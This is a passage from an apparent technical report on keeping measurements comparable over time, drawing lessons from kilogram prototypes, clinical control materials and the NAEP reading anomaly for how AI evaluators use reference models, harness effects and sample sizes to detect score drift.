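| 3 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.44 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 10.76 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 10.84 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 10.86 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.88 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 11.17 |

The first EWMA value is 0.2 × 11.8 + 0.8 × 10.12 = 10.46. The eighth is above the EWMA limit of 11.15, so the chart signals a fault. No single reading comes near the Shewhart action limit of 13.22. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing that limit, so the average wait for a signal is about 44 readings. NIST's extra rules would also have flagged the eighth reading, because it is the eighth in a row above the mean.

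A sudden large error, by contrast, shows up sooner on the Shewhart chart. If one reading jumps to 14.0, the Shewhart chart signals at once, but the EWMA rises only to 10.90, which is within its limit. If the next reading is normal, the EWMA chart never signals. If the fault persists, a second reading of 14.0 takes the EWMA to 11.52, over its limit.

The EWMA usually detects slow drift sooner than single readings do. If the balance gains 0.1 with every reading, the expected value of a single reading passes 13.22 at the 31st reading, while the expected EWMA passes 11.15 at the 15th. In practice, chance will make either crossing earlier or later. According to *Control charts*, a page from Senegal's standards body, ASN, the international standard on EWMA charts recommends them where small shifts matter, results arrive slowly and testing is expensive. All three conditions are common in AI evaluation.

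NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* compares Shewhart and EWMA charts using readings of a kilogram check standard. NIST set the limits from readings taken before 1985 and plotted the later ones. Only a few points crossed the Shewhart limits, and the small shift after 1985 was visible only in the plot as a whole. The EWMA crossed its limits several times after 1986. NIST suggests that a reference standard may have been damaged or changed in value, but the chart could not establish that.

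### Finding out what changed

NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists three causes of a lasting shift: a change in the reference standard, the check standard or the procedure. The laboratory has to work out which one applies, and the direction of the shift is a first clue. If the reference weight has lost 20 micrograms (µg) since its calibration, the check standard and every customer's weight will seem 20 µg too heavy. If the check standard has lost 20 µg, it will measure lighter, but customers' results will still be right.

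But a check standard that seems 20 µg heavier may really have gained 20 µg, perhaps from dirt. The balance gives only the difference between two objects, as the comparison of the two chains did. The laboratory therefore needs more objects:

| What changed | Same check standard, different reference | Different check standard, usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| The usual reference | Old value | Shifted |
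| The check standard | Shifted | Old value |
| The procedure | Usually shifted | Usually shifted |

Records help with the third row. NIST's mass procedure lists possible causes of a sudden shift, including that someone switched or damaged the standards, installed new software without proper validation, or failed to enter new values after a calibration, or that the calibration provider cleaned the weights. NIST advises checking whether the shift matches the direction and size of a recent change in a standard's calibrated value. A match to the microgram would strongly suggest that a spreadsheet still contains the old value.

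An AI evaluator could apply the same logic with two frozen models, one on its own hardware and one behind a provider's API. If both scores shift, the harness they share is the more likely cause. If only the API model's score shifts, the evaluator should first suspect a change on the provider's side, although a harness change can also affect just one model.

Eicke and colleagues also recommend tracking the differences between a laboratory's own reference standards in the years between outside calibrations. The differences show when one standard departs from the rest, but not when all of them change together.

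### A separate chart for short-term scatter

An instrument can become less precise without its average reading changing. In a simulated example, Eicke and colleagues measure a 3 mm gauge three times per session. One session gives 3.003, 2.997 and 3.003 mm, and another gives 3.001 mm all three times. Both average 3.001 mm, so they look identical on a chart of means, and only a chart of standard deviations shows that the first session was much noisier.

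NIST's *Monitoring short-term precision* sets an upper limit for this second chart. A new standard deviation is acceptable if

s_new < s₁·√F

where s₁ pools the standard deviations of past sessions, and F comes from a statistical table that allows for the number of readings. With four readings in the new session, 30 past sessions of four and a 5% false-alarm rate, F is about 2.7, so the limit is roughly 1.6 times the usual scatter. NIST applied the method to a balance for kilogram weights and found two outliers and a slight loss of precision over the years.

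Laboratories read the two charts together. If the mean is outside its action limits and the scatter is normal, NIST's procedure for check standards points to a systematic error, such as a changed reference. Larger scatter indicates a loss of precision, which may come from an untrained new staff member or a balance that needs service, according to NIST's mass procedure. Eicke and colleagues note that unusually small scatter may mean the readings come from more than one process, or that the laboratory has found a way to improve its precision permanently.

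### Correcting for drift or stopping work

Some faults need no correction or repair. NIST's *Remedial actions* lists chance, a setup mistake and an error in recording the result as examples. The laboratory discards the measurement and repeats the sequence. If the second attempt is normal, the laboratory continues its work.

A laboratory can correct for drift that it has measured and can predict. Eicke and colleagues report eight calibrations of an electronic 10-volt reference over about 40 months, during which its output rose from 2.0 to 8.6 microvolts above nominal. A straight line fitted to the eight points rises by about 0.17 microvolt a month, and the points scatter around it by about 0.6 microvolt. The laboratory can use the line to predict the present value and set its control limits around the line instead of around a fixed mean. Drift usually has no physical reason to be linear, so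 Eicke and colleagues insist on testing the line again with every new calibration. A past rate may not continue, as with Chain A, which wore far more slowly in 1794 than its 1791 rate predicted.

If an offset of unknown origin is less than one standard deviation, NIST allows a laboratory to leave it uncorrected and add it to the stated uncertainty. After a larger change, the laboratory has to find the cause and fix it, or set new limits from recent data and record why it dropped the old ones. It does not release results while the process is out of control.

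When a check standard is due to be replaced, the old and new standards need a period of overlap. Some laboratories use a batch of material as their check standard and consume a little at each test. The standards organisation ASTM (2018) tells them to test the new batch in parallel with the old one before the old one runs out. Similarly, an evaluator whose provider announces the retirement of a reference model could run its successor alongside it before it is retired.

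### One kilogram in a vault

All these methods assume that a laboratory has access to a better standard. From 1889 to 2019, no mass standard was better than the International Prototype Kilogram (IPK), because the kilogram was defined as its mass. The IPK is a platinum-iridium cylinder, about 39 mm high and wide, kept at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) describes its vault, which opens only with three keys, each held by a different official or institution.

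BIPM used the IPK very little. It calibrated the first national copies against the IPK in the 1880s. When it first checked those copies, between 1899 and 1911, it relied on the average of a group of them instead of the IPK. The results were so steady that one of its scientists predicted the kilogram would be stable to one part in 100 million, or 10 µg, for 10,000 years. BIPM next used the IPK in 1939 and 1946, when it compared it with its six official copies, which are kept in the same safe. It used the IPK again in a general check from 1988 to 1992, and next in the 2014 comparison.

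By the end of the 1988–1992 check, the prediction looked doubtful. Davis plots the six official copies and one other BIPM prototype, no. 25. Six of these seven had gained mass relative to the IPK, most by about 50 µg in a century. Gains also appeared in 22 of the 27 other prototypes in the check.

The obvious suspect was the odd one out, the IPK. But the weighings gave only differences:

apparent gain of a copy = real gain of the copy − real gain of the IPK

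An apparent gain of 50 µg could mean that the copy had gained 50, that the IPK had lost 50, or that each had changed by a smaller amount. A change common to all the prototypes would not appear at all. Agreement among most of the copies could not show which prototypes had changed, because the copies were made of the same alloy and might share a cause of drift. The IPK was also stored differently, under three glass bells while the copies had two, and BIPM had at first tried to keep it in a partial vacuum. In 1946 BIPM cleaned the IPK and its copies but did not measure how much mass the cleaning removed. Davis concludes that the question was open, since nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for either a steady gain or a steady loss.

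A reserved standard had lost mass before. In 1880 the future IPK matched its predecessor, the platinum Kilogramme des Archives, but by 1939 BIPM had found that the older kilogram had lost about 430 µg.

### The comparison of 2014

While the IPK stayed in its safe after 1992, BIPM calibrated countries' kilogram standards against a set of working standards made of the same alloy. It compared the working standards with one another, treated the ones that seemed most stable as correct and adjusted the values of the rest. In 2013 it estimated the uncertainty of the resulting mass unit at 7 µg.

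Stock reported in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (2015) that every working standard had lost mass relative to the IPK since 1992, by between 18 and 88 µg. BIPM had noticed that the standards were drifting apart, but not that they were all getting lighter. As a result, the masses it assigned to the weights it calibrated were up to 35 µg too high.

The evidence that the working standards had lost mass, rather than the IPK gaining it, was much better this time than in 1992. The six official copies, which BIPM had also left unused, had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the IPK. So had prototype no. 34, which had sat unused at the French Academy of Sciences. The working standards that BIPM had used most often had lost the most mass. Wear easily explains this pattern. If the IPK had gained mass instead, eight rarely used objects in two places would have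 to have gained almost the same amount.

The agreement with the copies was a surprise, because at the earlier rate of 50 µg a century they should have gained about another 11 µg relative to the IPK in 22 years. Stock reported that the long-term drift was "not confirmed". This makes a steady natural process a less likely cause of the old divergence, but does not show whether the IPK or the copies changed before 1992.

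De Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, examined the wear in more detail. Between the 1988–1992 check and 2016, BIPM weighed the IPK 55 times and working standard no. 88 1,963 times. De Mirandés modelled the mass of each standard as

m(t) = m₀ + γ·(t − t_c) + Σ ω_b·N_b

Here m₀ is the starting mass, and γ is the rate at which dirt has built up since the last cleaning, at time t_c. N_b is the number of weighings on balance b, and ω_b is the change in mass per weighing on that balance. One balance seemed to cause wear, while another seemed to cause almost none despite a very large number of weighings. The wear continued after 2014. Depending on the version of the model, the heavily used standard no. 42′ lost another 7 to 14 µg by November 2016, while nos. 9 and 31, which BIPM used much less, changed by less than 2 µg.

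The number of weighings alone does not predict the loss well. BIPM had weighed prototypes no. 25 and no. 73 almost equally often, 265 and 264 times by 2016, yet the 2014 comparison showed that no. 25 had lost 18 µg and no. 73 had lost 33 µg. A correction based on the number of weighings would have been wrong for at least one of them, so the actual loss had to be measured by comparison with a less-used object.

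The practical damage was modest. CIPM (2015), the international committee that supervises BIPM, noted that national laboratories stated uncertainties of 28 to 1,850 µg for 1 kg calibrations, so an error of 35 µg mattered mainly to those with the smallest uncertainties. Even so, BIPM had to correct certificates for 1 kg standards going back to January 2003, and CIPM recommended correcting measurements of the Planck constant, which was about to become the basis of the kilogram.

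### Different standards for different rates of use

In 2015 BIPM divided its working standards into three groups by how often it uses them. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, gives the schedule:

| Group | Number of standards | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | 6 | 4 to 10 times a year |
| Limited use | 3 | Once a year |
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once in five years |

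The IPK and its official copies rank above all three. BIPM also grouped its customers' calibrations into two batches a year, which reduced the number of weighings but meant the service was not always available.

The new system protected the standards from wear, but it still missed a shared drift for several years. Cleaning the exceptional-use standards in 2019 removed 9 µg of contamination, or 1.8 µg for each year since 2014. Yearly comparisons with the limited-use standards had not revealed this, presumably because those standards were gaining contamination at a similar rate. BIPM assumed that the current-use standards had gained mass at the same steady rate, and in February 2021 it sent its customers corrections ranging from 1.8 µg for 2015 to 7.2 µg for 2018. A rarely used standard still ages, and if it ages at the same rate as the working standards, comparing them will not reveal the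 change. In AI evaluation, a held-back set of tasks would have the same weakness if it relied on the same web pages or code libraries as the tasks in regular use.

Since 2019, BIPM's *SI Brochure* has defined the kilogram by fixing the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, rather than by a physical object. Laboratories can now, in principle, measure whether the IPK itself gains or loses mass, but their experiments do not yet agree as closely as their stated uncertainties imply they should. BIPM's *Mass metrology* explains that until they do, countries will base their mass calibrations on a "consensus value".

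## Clinical laboratories and school testing: when the reference item misleads

Laboratories that calibrate weights can easily find a check standard that resembles their customers' items, because one steel kilogram behaves on a balance much like another. Hospital laboratories also measure check standards and plot the readings on control charts, but they test blood, which soon spoils. Their check standards have to last for months, so manufacturers process the material, and it may then react differently from fresh blood when the method changes. School tests have a similar weakness. Students can find a question easier even though its wording is unchanged, because it now comes earlier in the booklet or because they have seen it before.

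### Control materials and patients' blood

An analyser measures a substance in blood by mixing the sample with chemicals called reagents. Manufacturers supply reagents in batches, or lots, which differ slightly. The laboratory's check standard is a *control material*, often made from blood.

*Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* describes how producers make similar materials for comparing laboratories. They pool specimens from patients, add more of the substance being measured, and stabilise or freeze-dry the mixture. Processing can change a protein's structure, and an additive can interfere with the measurement, as anticoagulants can in hormone tests.

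Suppose a control has read 100 units for months, then reads 106 on the day the laboratory opens a new lot of reagent. If the new reagent is reacting to a stabiliser in the control, patients' results have not changed. A laboratory that recalibrates its analyser to bring the control back to 100 will then report every patient's result about 6% too low. A new lot can also read patients' blood 6% too high while the control stays at 100, so the chart shows no change.

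*Commutability* would prevent both errors. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process to verify the traceability* defines it as a material's ability to behave like a patient sample when different methods or laboratories test it.

A control can have this property at one concentration and lack it at another. *Different Analytical Modes on Automatic Hematology Analyzers for Testing Quality Control Materials* compared two brands of blood-count control on two makes of analyser. The researchers ran patients' samples on both machines and fitted a line that predicts the second machine's reading from the first's. Around the line they drew a range that should contain 95% of further patient samples. A control passes if its reading on the second machine falls within that range. One brand gave these white-cell counts, in billions per litre:

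| Control | First analyser | Second analyser | Range expected for patients' blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.73 |
| Medium | 7.72 | 7.76 | 7.49–8.08 |
| High | 15.77 | 16.77 | 15.70–16.31 |

The high control read 1.0 higher on the second machine, but the line predicts a rise of only 0.23 for a patient's sample with the same count. Anyone who relied on the control would have overestimated the difference between the machines about fourfold. For red-cell counts, three of the six controls failed, two of them at the high level.

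### Evidence from 661 lot changes

*Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2011) used records that laboratories had made while checking new reagent lots. The records covered 661 lot changes, 82 substances, 18 control materials and seven types of instrument. At each change, the laboratory had measured both controls and patients' samples with the old and new lots. Laboratories often ran more than one control per change, which gave 1,483 comparisons. For each one, the researchers used a t-test to judge whether the control had shifted by a different amount from the patients' samples.

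In 40.9% of the comparisons, it had. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 5%. They also divided the comparisons by how far the control had moved, measured in standard deviations (SD) of its usual scatter:

| Shift in the control | Share of comparisons | Control's shift differed from patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 SD | 83.1% | 37.7% |
| 1 SD or more | 16.9% | 57.0% |

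These percentages correspond to about 465 mismatches in the first row and 143 in the second. More than three-quarters of the mismatches occurred when the control had moved by less than 1 SD, which would look like ordinary scatter on a control chart. When the control had moved further, its shift was a poor guide to the change in patients' results more than half the time.

A statistically significant mismatch may be too small to affect anyone's treatment. The percentages also combine cases where mainly the control shifted with cases where mainly the patients' results did. Even so, mismatches were common enough to support the researchers' conclusion that laboratories could not use these controls to verify that patients' results stayed consistent between lots.

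### Testing patients' samples instead

A laboratory can avoid the problem by keeping some of the old lot and measuring the same patients' samples with both lots. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* gives two general criteria for accepting a new lot, but notes that each laboratory has its own rules and that most do not follow these criteria. The control should read within two standard deviations of its target for the old lot, and patients' results should differ by less than 10% between lots. The 2011 findings are good reason to trust the second criterion more. However, laboratories have trouble finding patients' samples that cover the whole measuring range, so a new lot may pass on ordinary samples and still give wrong results at the extremes.

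Once a new lot has passed, the laboratory can give the control a new target based on readings with that lot. The control is then useful again for detecting faults until the next change of lot.

Laboratories can also monitor the average of their patients' results. If single results have a standard deviation of 15 units, the average of 225 unrelated results has a standard deviation of 1 unit, so a shift of 5 units stands out. The method uses real samples and needs no extra measurements. But the average also moves when the mix of patients changes, for example when a kidney clinic starts sending in its samples.

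In an AI evaluation, the reference model serves as the control material. A model that always stops early, for example, is not commutable for a change in the time limit, because its score may stay the same while other models' scores change. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running several models under both setups, including some as capable as the newest ones under test. Weak models alone may miss a problem that affects stronger ones, just as the blood-count controls passed at low levels and failed at high ones.

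### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that has tested national samples of students since 1969. It reports results for groups, not individuals, and one of its main purposes is to measure change over time. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, recounts how the Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the programme in 1983 and redesigned it. In the old design, the questions were played aloud from a tape that set the pace, so everyone in a room had to use the same booklet. ETS dropped the tapes from the main assessment and gave students in the same room different booklets.

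These changes threatened comparisons with earlier years. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP guarded against this in 1982, 1984 and 1986 by testing additional "bridge samples" of students under conditions close to the old ones. The term *bridging study* comes from this kind of work.

The 1986 reading results nevertheless showed large falls since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP officials did not believe them. Scores for 13-year-olds and scores in other subjects looked normal. State officials and test publishers had seen no similar decline. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends and began to look for a fault.

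*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Officials had also considered and dismissed the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day. The remaining possible causes were the many changes NAEP had made to the assessment between 1984 and 1986. Beaton and colleagues could neither rule these out nor estimate their effect from the existing data.

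The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) summarises the panel's findings. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and most of the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker students most. They also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. Stricter graduation rules might have led more students to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds still in school.

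One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. Haertel replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

The test date alone could have had a noticeable effect. *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter by a US expert committee on national test scores, estimates that moving the date by three months could change average fourth-grade reading scores by up to 16 points. At that rate, a 22-day shift would change younger children's average scores by up to about 4 points. The real changes that NAEP is meant to detect can be just as small. K-12 Dive reports that 9-year-olds' average reading score rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025. The two figures come from different NAEP assessments, so the comparison is only rough.

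### Both tests in the same year

In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to students. The invented scores below show how this separates a change in the test from a change in the students:

| Year | Score on the 1984 test | Score on the 1986 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 210 | |
| 1986 | | 203 |
| 1988 | 210 | 205 |

Scores appeared to fall 7 points from 1984 to 1986. But in 1988, similar students scored 5 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 test. The change of test therefore explains 5 of the 7 points. The other 2 are a real decline, from which students had recovered by 1988.

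The actual results had the same pattern. NAEP published them in a technical report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990; usually cited as Beaton and Zwick). *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) says they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level in 1988, but it doesn't give the effect of the new test in points. Most of the apparent fall probably occurred because NAEP asked questions from 1984 in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) later attributed the drop "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions.

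The original scores for 13-year-olds had risen slightly, and officials had taken this as a sign that the results for the other two age groups were wrong. If 13-year-olds' reading had declined slightly, the new test had raised their scores while lowering those of the other groups. In that case, the 13-year-olds' result was also affected even though it looked normal, and applying the same correction to all three ages would have made it worse.

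Zwick, Beaton and colleagues wrote that the results were still "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

The calculation assumes that the new test had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988. Kolen points out that studies linking two tests generally depend on an assumption like this, and that the only way to check it is to repeat the studies in other years. The 1988 results do count against Chall's explanation, because a lasting change in teaching should have kept scores low on the old test as well.

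NAEP then kept two assessments. The main one could change as schools and testing methods changed, while the long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures so that its results would remain comparable with earlier ones.

### Anchor items

Few testing programmes can reuse a whole test for decades, especially if the results affect students' futures and schools have a reason to find out the questions. A common alternative is to write mostly new questions each year and repeat a few old ones. Statisticians use these repeated questions, called *anchor items*, to put scores from different years on the same scale.

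Suppose this year's children read as well as last year's, and the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Both groups answer 60% of the ordinary questions correctly. Last year's children also got 60% of the anchor items right, but this year's get 64%, only because the anchors now come earlier in the booklet. The statisticians conclude that this year's children are better readers and that the new questions must be harder, since these children got only 60% of them right. They raise this year's scores to compensate.

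Much the same thing probably happened in Florida in 2006. The share of third-graders whom the state classed as proficient in reading rose from 67% to 75% in one year, then fell to 69% in 2007. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues investigated the jump for the state in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* (2007). The test had up to 28 anchor items, about seven in each of four versions of the booklet. In 2006 the anchors appeared an average of 19.4 positions earlier than in their previous use, compared with 4.6 positions earlier in 2007. The further forward an item had moved, the more its share of correct answers tended to rise (correlation −0.58).

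Geisinger and colleagues considered the move by far the most likely explanation. They still thought some of the gain was real, but could not work out how much. No suitable formula existed for correcting for an item's position, so they advised the state not to rescore the 2006 tests. The state could have measured the effect directly in 2006 by giving the anchors in their old positions to one random group of children and in their new positions to another.

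Anchor items also become easier when people know them. *Environment for Embedding* explains that students remember questions and discuss them, and that teachers who have administered a test may work near-copies into their lessons. If one state tests in October and another uses the same questions in April, students in the second state have an advantage. Florida's anchors did not count towards students' scores, so the state could keep them secret when it published the rest of the test. When AI benchmark tasks become public, the same problem occurs on a larger scale.

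A question can become easier even if nobody leaks it. Kolen recounts Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used in four assessments between 1978 and 1988. More students answered it correctly over time, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they had become better at science.

To find such questions, NAEP checks whether each one still works as it did in earlier assessments, and drops those whose statistics have changed a lot. This can identify one question that has become easier relative to the rest. But if all the questions become easier together, the results look the same as a real improvement. Comparisons among BIPM's working standards missed their shared loss of mass for the same reason.

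### Changing the test on purpose

By 2004 NAEP wanted to update the long-term trend assessment, partly by offering accommodations to students with disabilities and to those still learning English. This time it measured the effect of the changes by running the old and new versions in parallel during the 2003–04 school year. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* presents the results, which according to Haertel differed by just a few points. Some of the difference may come from the students themselves, because the new version included more who needed accommodations. NAEP reported both sets of results on the existing scale and has continued the trend line from the new version.

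Running both procedures on real subjects is a stronger test than remeasuring a control or an anchor item, because it does not assume that the stored item reacts as patients or students do. It is also easier with AI models than with people. Students may remember the first version of a test when they take the second, so a school test needs two groups, and chance differences between the groups add to the error. A frozen model keeps no memory between runs, so evaluators can run the same model under both setups, as the evaluation group METR did to compare two harnesses.

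A bridging study requires evaluators to know about the change and still have the old procedure. A laboratory opens a new reagent lot on a known date and can keep some of the old one. If a provider changes its serving stack without notice, the evaluator has no old version to run and can only compare new scores on reference tasks with stored ones.

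## Statistical theory: which changes a reference run can detect

Suppose an evaluator has a stored score of 60% for a reference model, reruns it and gets 57%. The fall may be due to chance, which the evaluator can check with more runs. If the fall is real, repeating the same run won't identify which part of the setup caused it. Whether the evaluator can identify the cause depends on what stayed fixed and what else they measured.

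### Why a difference has more than one explanation

Comparing two objects, a and b, gives only the difference between them, which was the problem with both the surveyors' chains and BIPM's prototypes. Adding a third object, c, gives only one more independent difference, since a − c = (a − b) + (b − c). That leaves two equations for three unknown changes. If a − b and a − c both rise by 5 while b − c stays the same, a may have grown by 5, or b and c may both have shrunk by exactly 5. The first explanation is usually more likely because it needs only one change, but that reasoning fails if b and c share a cause of drift, as BIPM's working standards did.

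The other way to settle the question is to know that one object did not change, as an evaluator knows of a local copy of a model's weights.

### Harness effects that differ between models

Even a model that is certainly unchanged may be a poor guide to other models, because a harness can suit one model better than another. For a fixed set of tasks, write the score of model m under the setup at time t as

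S(m, t) = A(m) + H(t) + I(m, t)

A is the model's ability, H is the harness effect common to all models, and I is the effect specific to that model in that harness. Let time 1 be March and time 2 September. The reference model r shifts by

S(r, 2) − S(r, 1) = [H(2) − H(1)] + [I(r, 2) − I(r, 1)]

The evaluator tests a new model n only in September and subtracts this shift to estimate its score under March's harness. The common effect H(2) cancels, which leaves

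A(n) + H(1) + I(n, 2) − [I(r, 2) − I(r, 1)]

The score n would really have had in March is A(n) + H(1) + I(n, 1). The error of the correction is therefore

[I(n, 2) − I(n, 1)] − [I(r, 2) − I(r, 1)]

This is the change in the new model's specific effect minus the change in the reference model's. The old model A scored 60% in March and 64% in September, and its successor B scored 66% in September. Suppose the new harness adds 3 points to every model, plus 1 more to A and 4 more to B. The evaluator sees that A rose by 4 points and subtracts 4 from B's score, which gives 62%, two points above A's March score. But B would have scored 59% under the old harness, one point below A.

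Averaging several reference models reduces the error of a correction, but it cannot remove the error from the new model's own specific change. If the specific changes are unrelated from model to model and have a standard deviation of τ, the error of a correction based on k reference models has a standard deviation of τ√(1 + 1/k). That is 1.41τ for one model and 1.12τ for four, and it never falls below τ. With a single reference whose specific change has a correlation of ρ with the new model's, the standard deviation is τ√(2(1 − ρ)). If ρ is above 0.5, this is below τ, so one similar model does better than any number of unrelated ones, which is the statistical case for commutable reference models.

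### How large the specific effects are

The common effect dominates in one large dataset. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad, so the voters are part of the instrument. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting this drift reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Specific effects remained for four models, three with a significant upward trend and one with a downward trend.

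METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve of success rate against task length, and until March 2026 a penalty term in its code made the curves too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' results by up to 20%. A weak reference model's time horizon would have risen after the penalty was removed, so using that change to correct strong models' results would have moved them in the wrong direction. METR did not need such a correction, because it could refit the stored results of every model.

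Coding benchmarks provide the most data on scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested nine cases on SWE-bench Verified in which the same two models had run in the same two scaffolds. In six, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models. EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who measured the effect of switching scaffolds on the older model and applied it to the newer one would be wrong by 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a scaffold with worked examples in the prompt was among the best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. That comparison used only 15 tasks, so a single task changes a score by almost 7 percentage points, and chance may account for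 much of the pattern.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted an equation like the one above to 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He measured ability in *logits*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On Terminal-Bench, differences between models accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, differences between scaffolds for 8%, and the specific pairing of model and scaffold for 4%. The pairing term was small, but an equation without it fitted the data clearly worse. Its standard deviation was 0.31 logits on Terminal-Bench and 0.56 among the SWE-bench runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects.

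A small increase of ε logits raises the chance of success on a task from p to about p + ε·p(1 − p). If p(1 − p) averages 0.10 over the tasks, a pairing effect of 0.31 logits corresponds to about 3 points and one of 0.56 logits to about 5.5. These figures overstate the true interaction, because Bulut's term also includes run-to-run noise and unrecorded differences between scaffold versions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the noise by repeating every combination of model and harness. A routine update to one scaffold should also matter less than a switch between scaffolds from different teams.

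Still, 4% of the variance can matter. The models on Terminal-Bench had a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits because they ranged from weak to strong. Two successive models from one company may differ by far less, and then a pairing effect of 0.3 logits could reverse their order.

More tasks do not remove this error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define the reliability of a ranking of models as

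V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/K + V(rest)/(T·K)]

where V is a variance, T the number of tasks and K the number of scaffolds. The common scaffold effect is absent because it shifts every model equally. As T grows, the terms divided by T vanish, but the model × scaffold term remains. Across the benchmarks they analysed, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Their estimates are rough, since nine of the 22 benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, but the algebra does not depend on them.

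### What each fixed part rules out

The table lists possible causes of a real change in a reference score. "Rest of the harness" means the scaffold, execution environment, scorer and analysis code.

| Tasks | Weights | Serving stack | Possible sources of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Rest of the harness |
| Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed | Serving stack; rest of the harness |
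| Fixed | Not fixed | Fixed | Weights; rest of the harness |
| Fixed | Unknown | Unknown | Weights; serving stack; rest of the harness |
| Not fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Tasks; rest of the harness |
| Not fixed | Unknown | Unknown | Any part |

The first row applies only when the evaluator runs an open-weight model on hardware and software it controls. The second row applies when an outside company serves the same model, provided the company uses the published weights. A model available only through its developer's API belongs in the fourth row. A dated version name is the developer's assurance that the weights are fixed, which the evaluator cannot check. For such a model, scores alone can't distinguish new weights from a new serving stack, however many runs the evaluator makes.

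Running a frozen local model in the same harness helps distinguish a change on the provider's side from one in the harness. To check the scorer, the evaluator can keep a set of old answers and score them again. Changes in the weights, serving stack or scaffold can't alter a stored answer, so a changed score must come from the scorer.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this idea for products that a language model judge scores continuously. Li kept a fixed set of answers with human marks and had the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. In one experiment, Li made the judge harsher while the product stayed the same. With 200 stored answers and one rescored for every five new items, the method never attributed the change to the product in 60 trials. With 50 stored answers and one rescored for every 20 new items, it did so in 48 of 60, because the product alarm went off long before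 the evidence about the judge had accumulated. An evaluator who measures the scorer much less often than the models risks the same mistake.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose an evaluator makes n runs in each of two periods, and a single result has variance v. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2v/n). A test at the 5% level reports a change when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the true change is δ, the measured difference scatters around δ, and it passes that threshold 80% of the time if δ is a further 0.84 standard errors away. So

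δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·√(2v/n)

n = 2v·(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 2v × 7.849 / δ²

The figure 7.849 comes from the unrounded values. If every run uses a new, randomly chosen task, each result is a pass or a fail with a probability of about 50%, and v = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To detect a change of 3 points, the evaluator needs

n = 2 × 0.25 × 7.849 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 runs in each period

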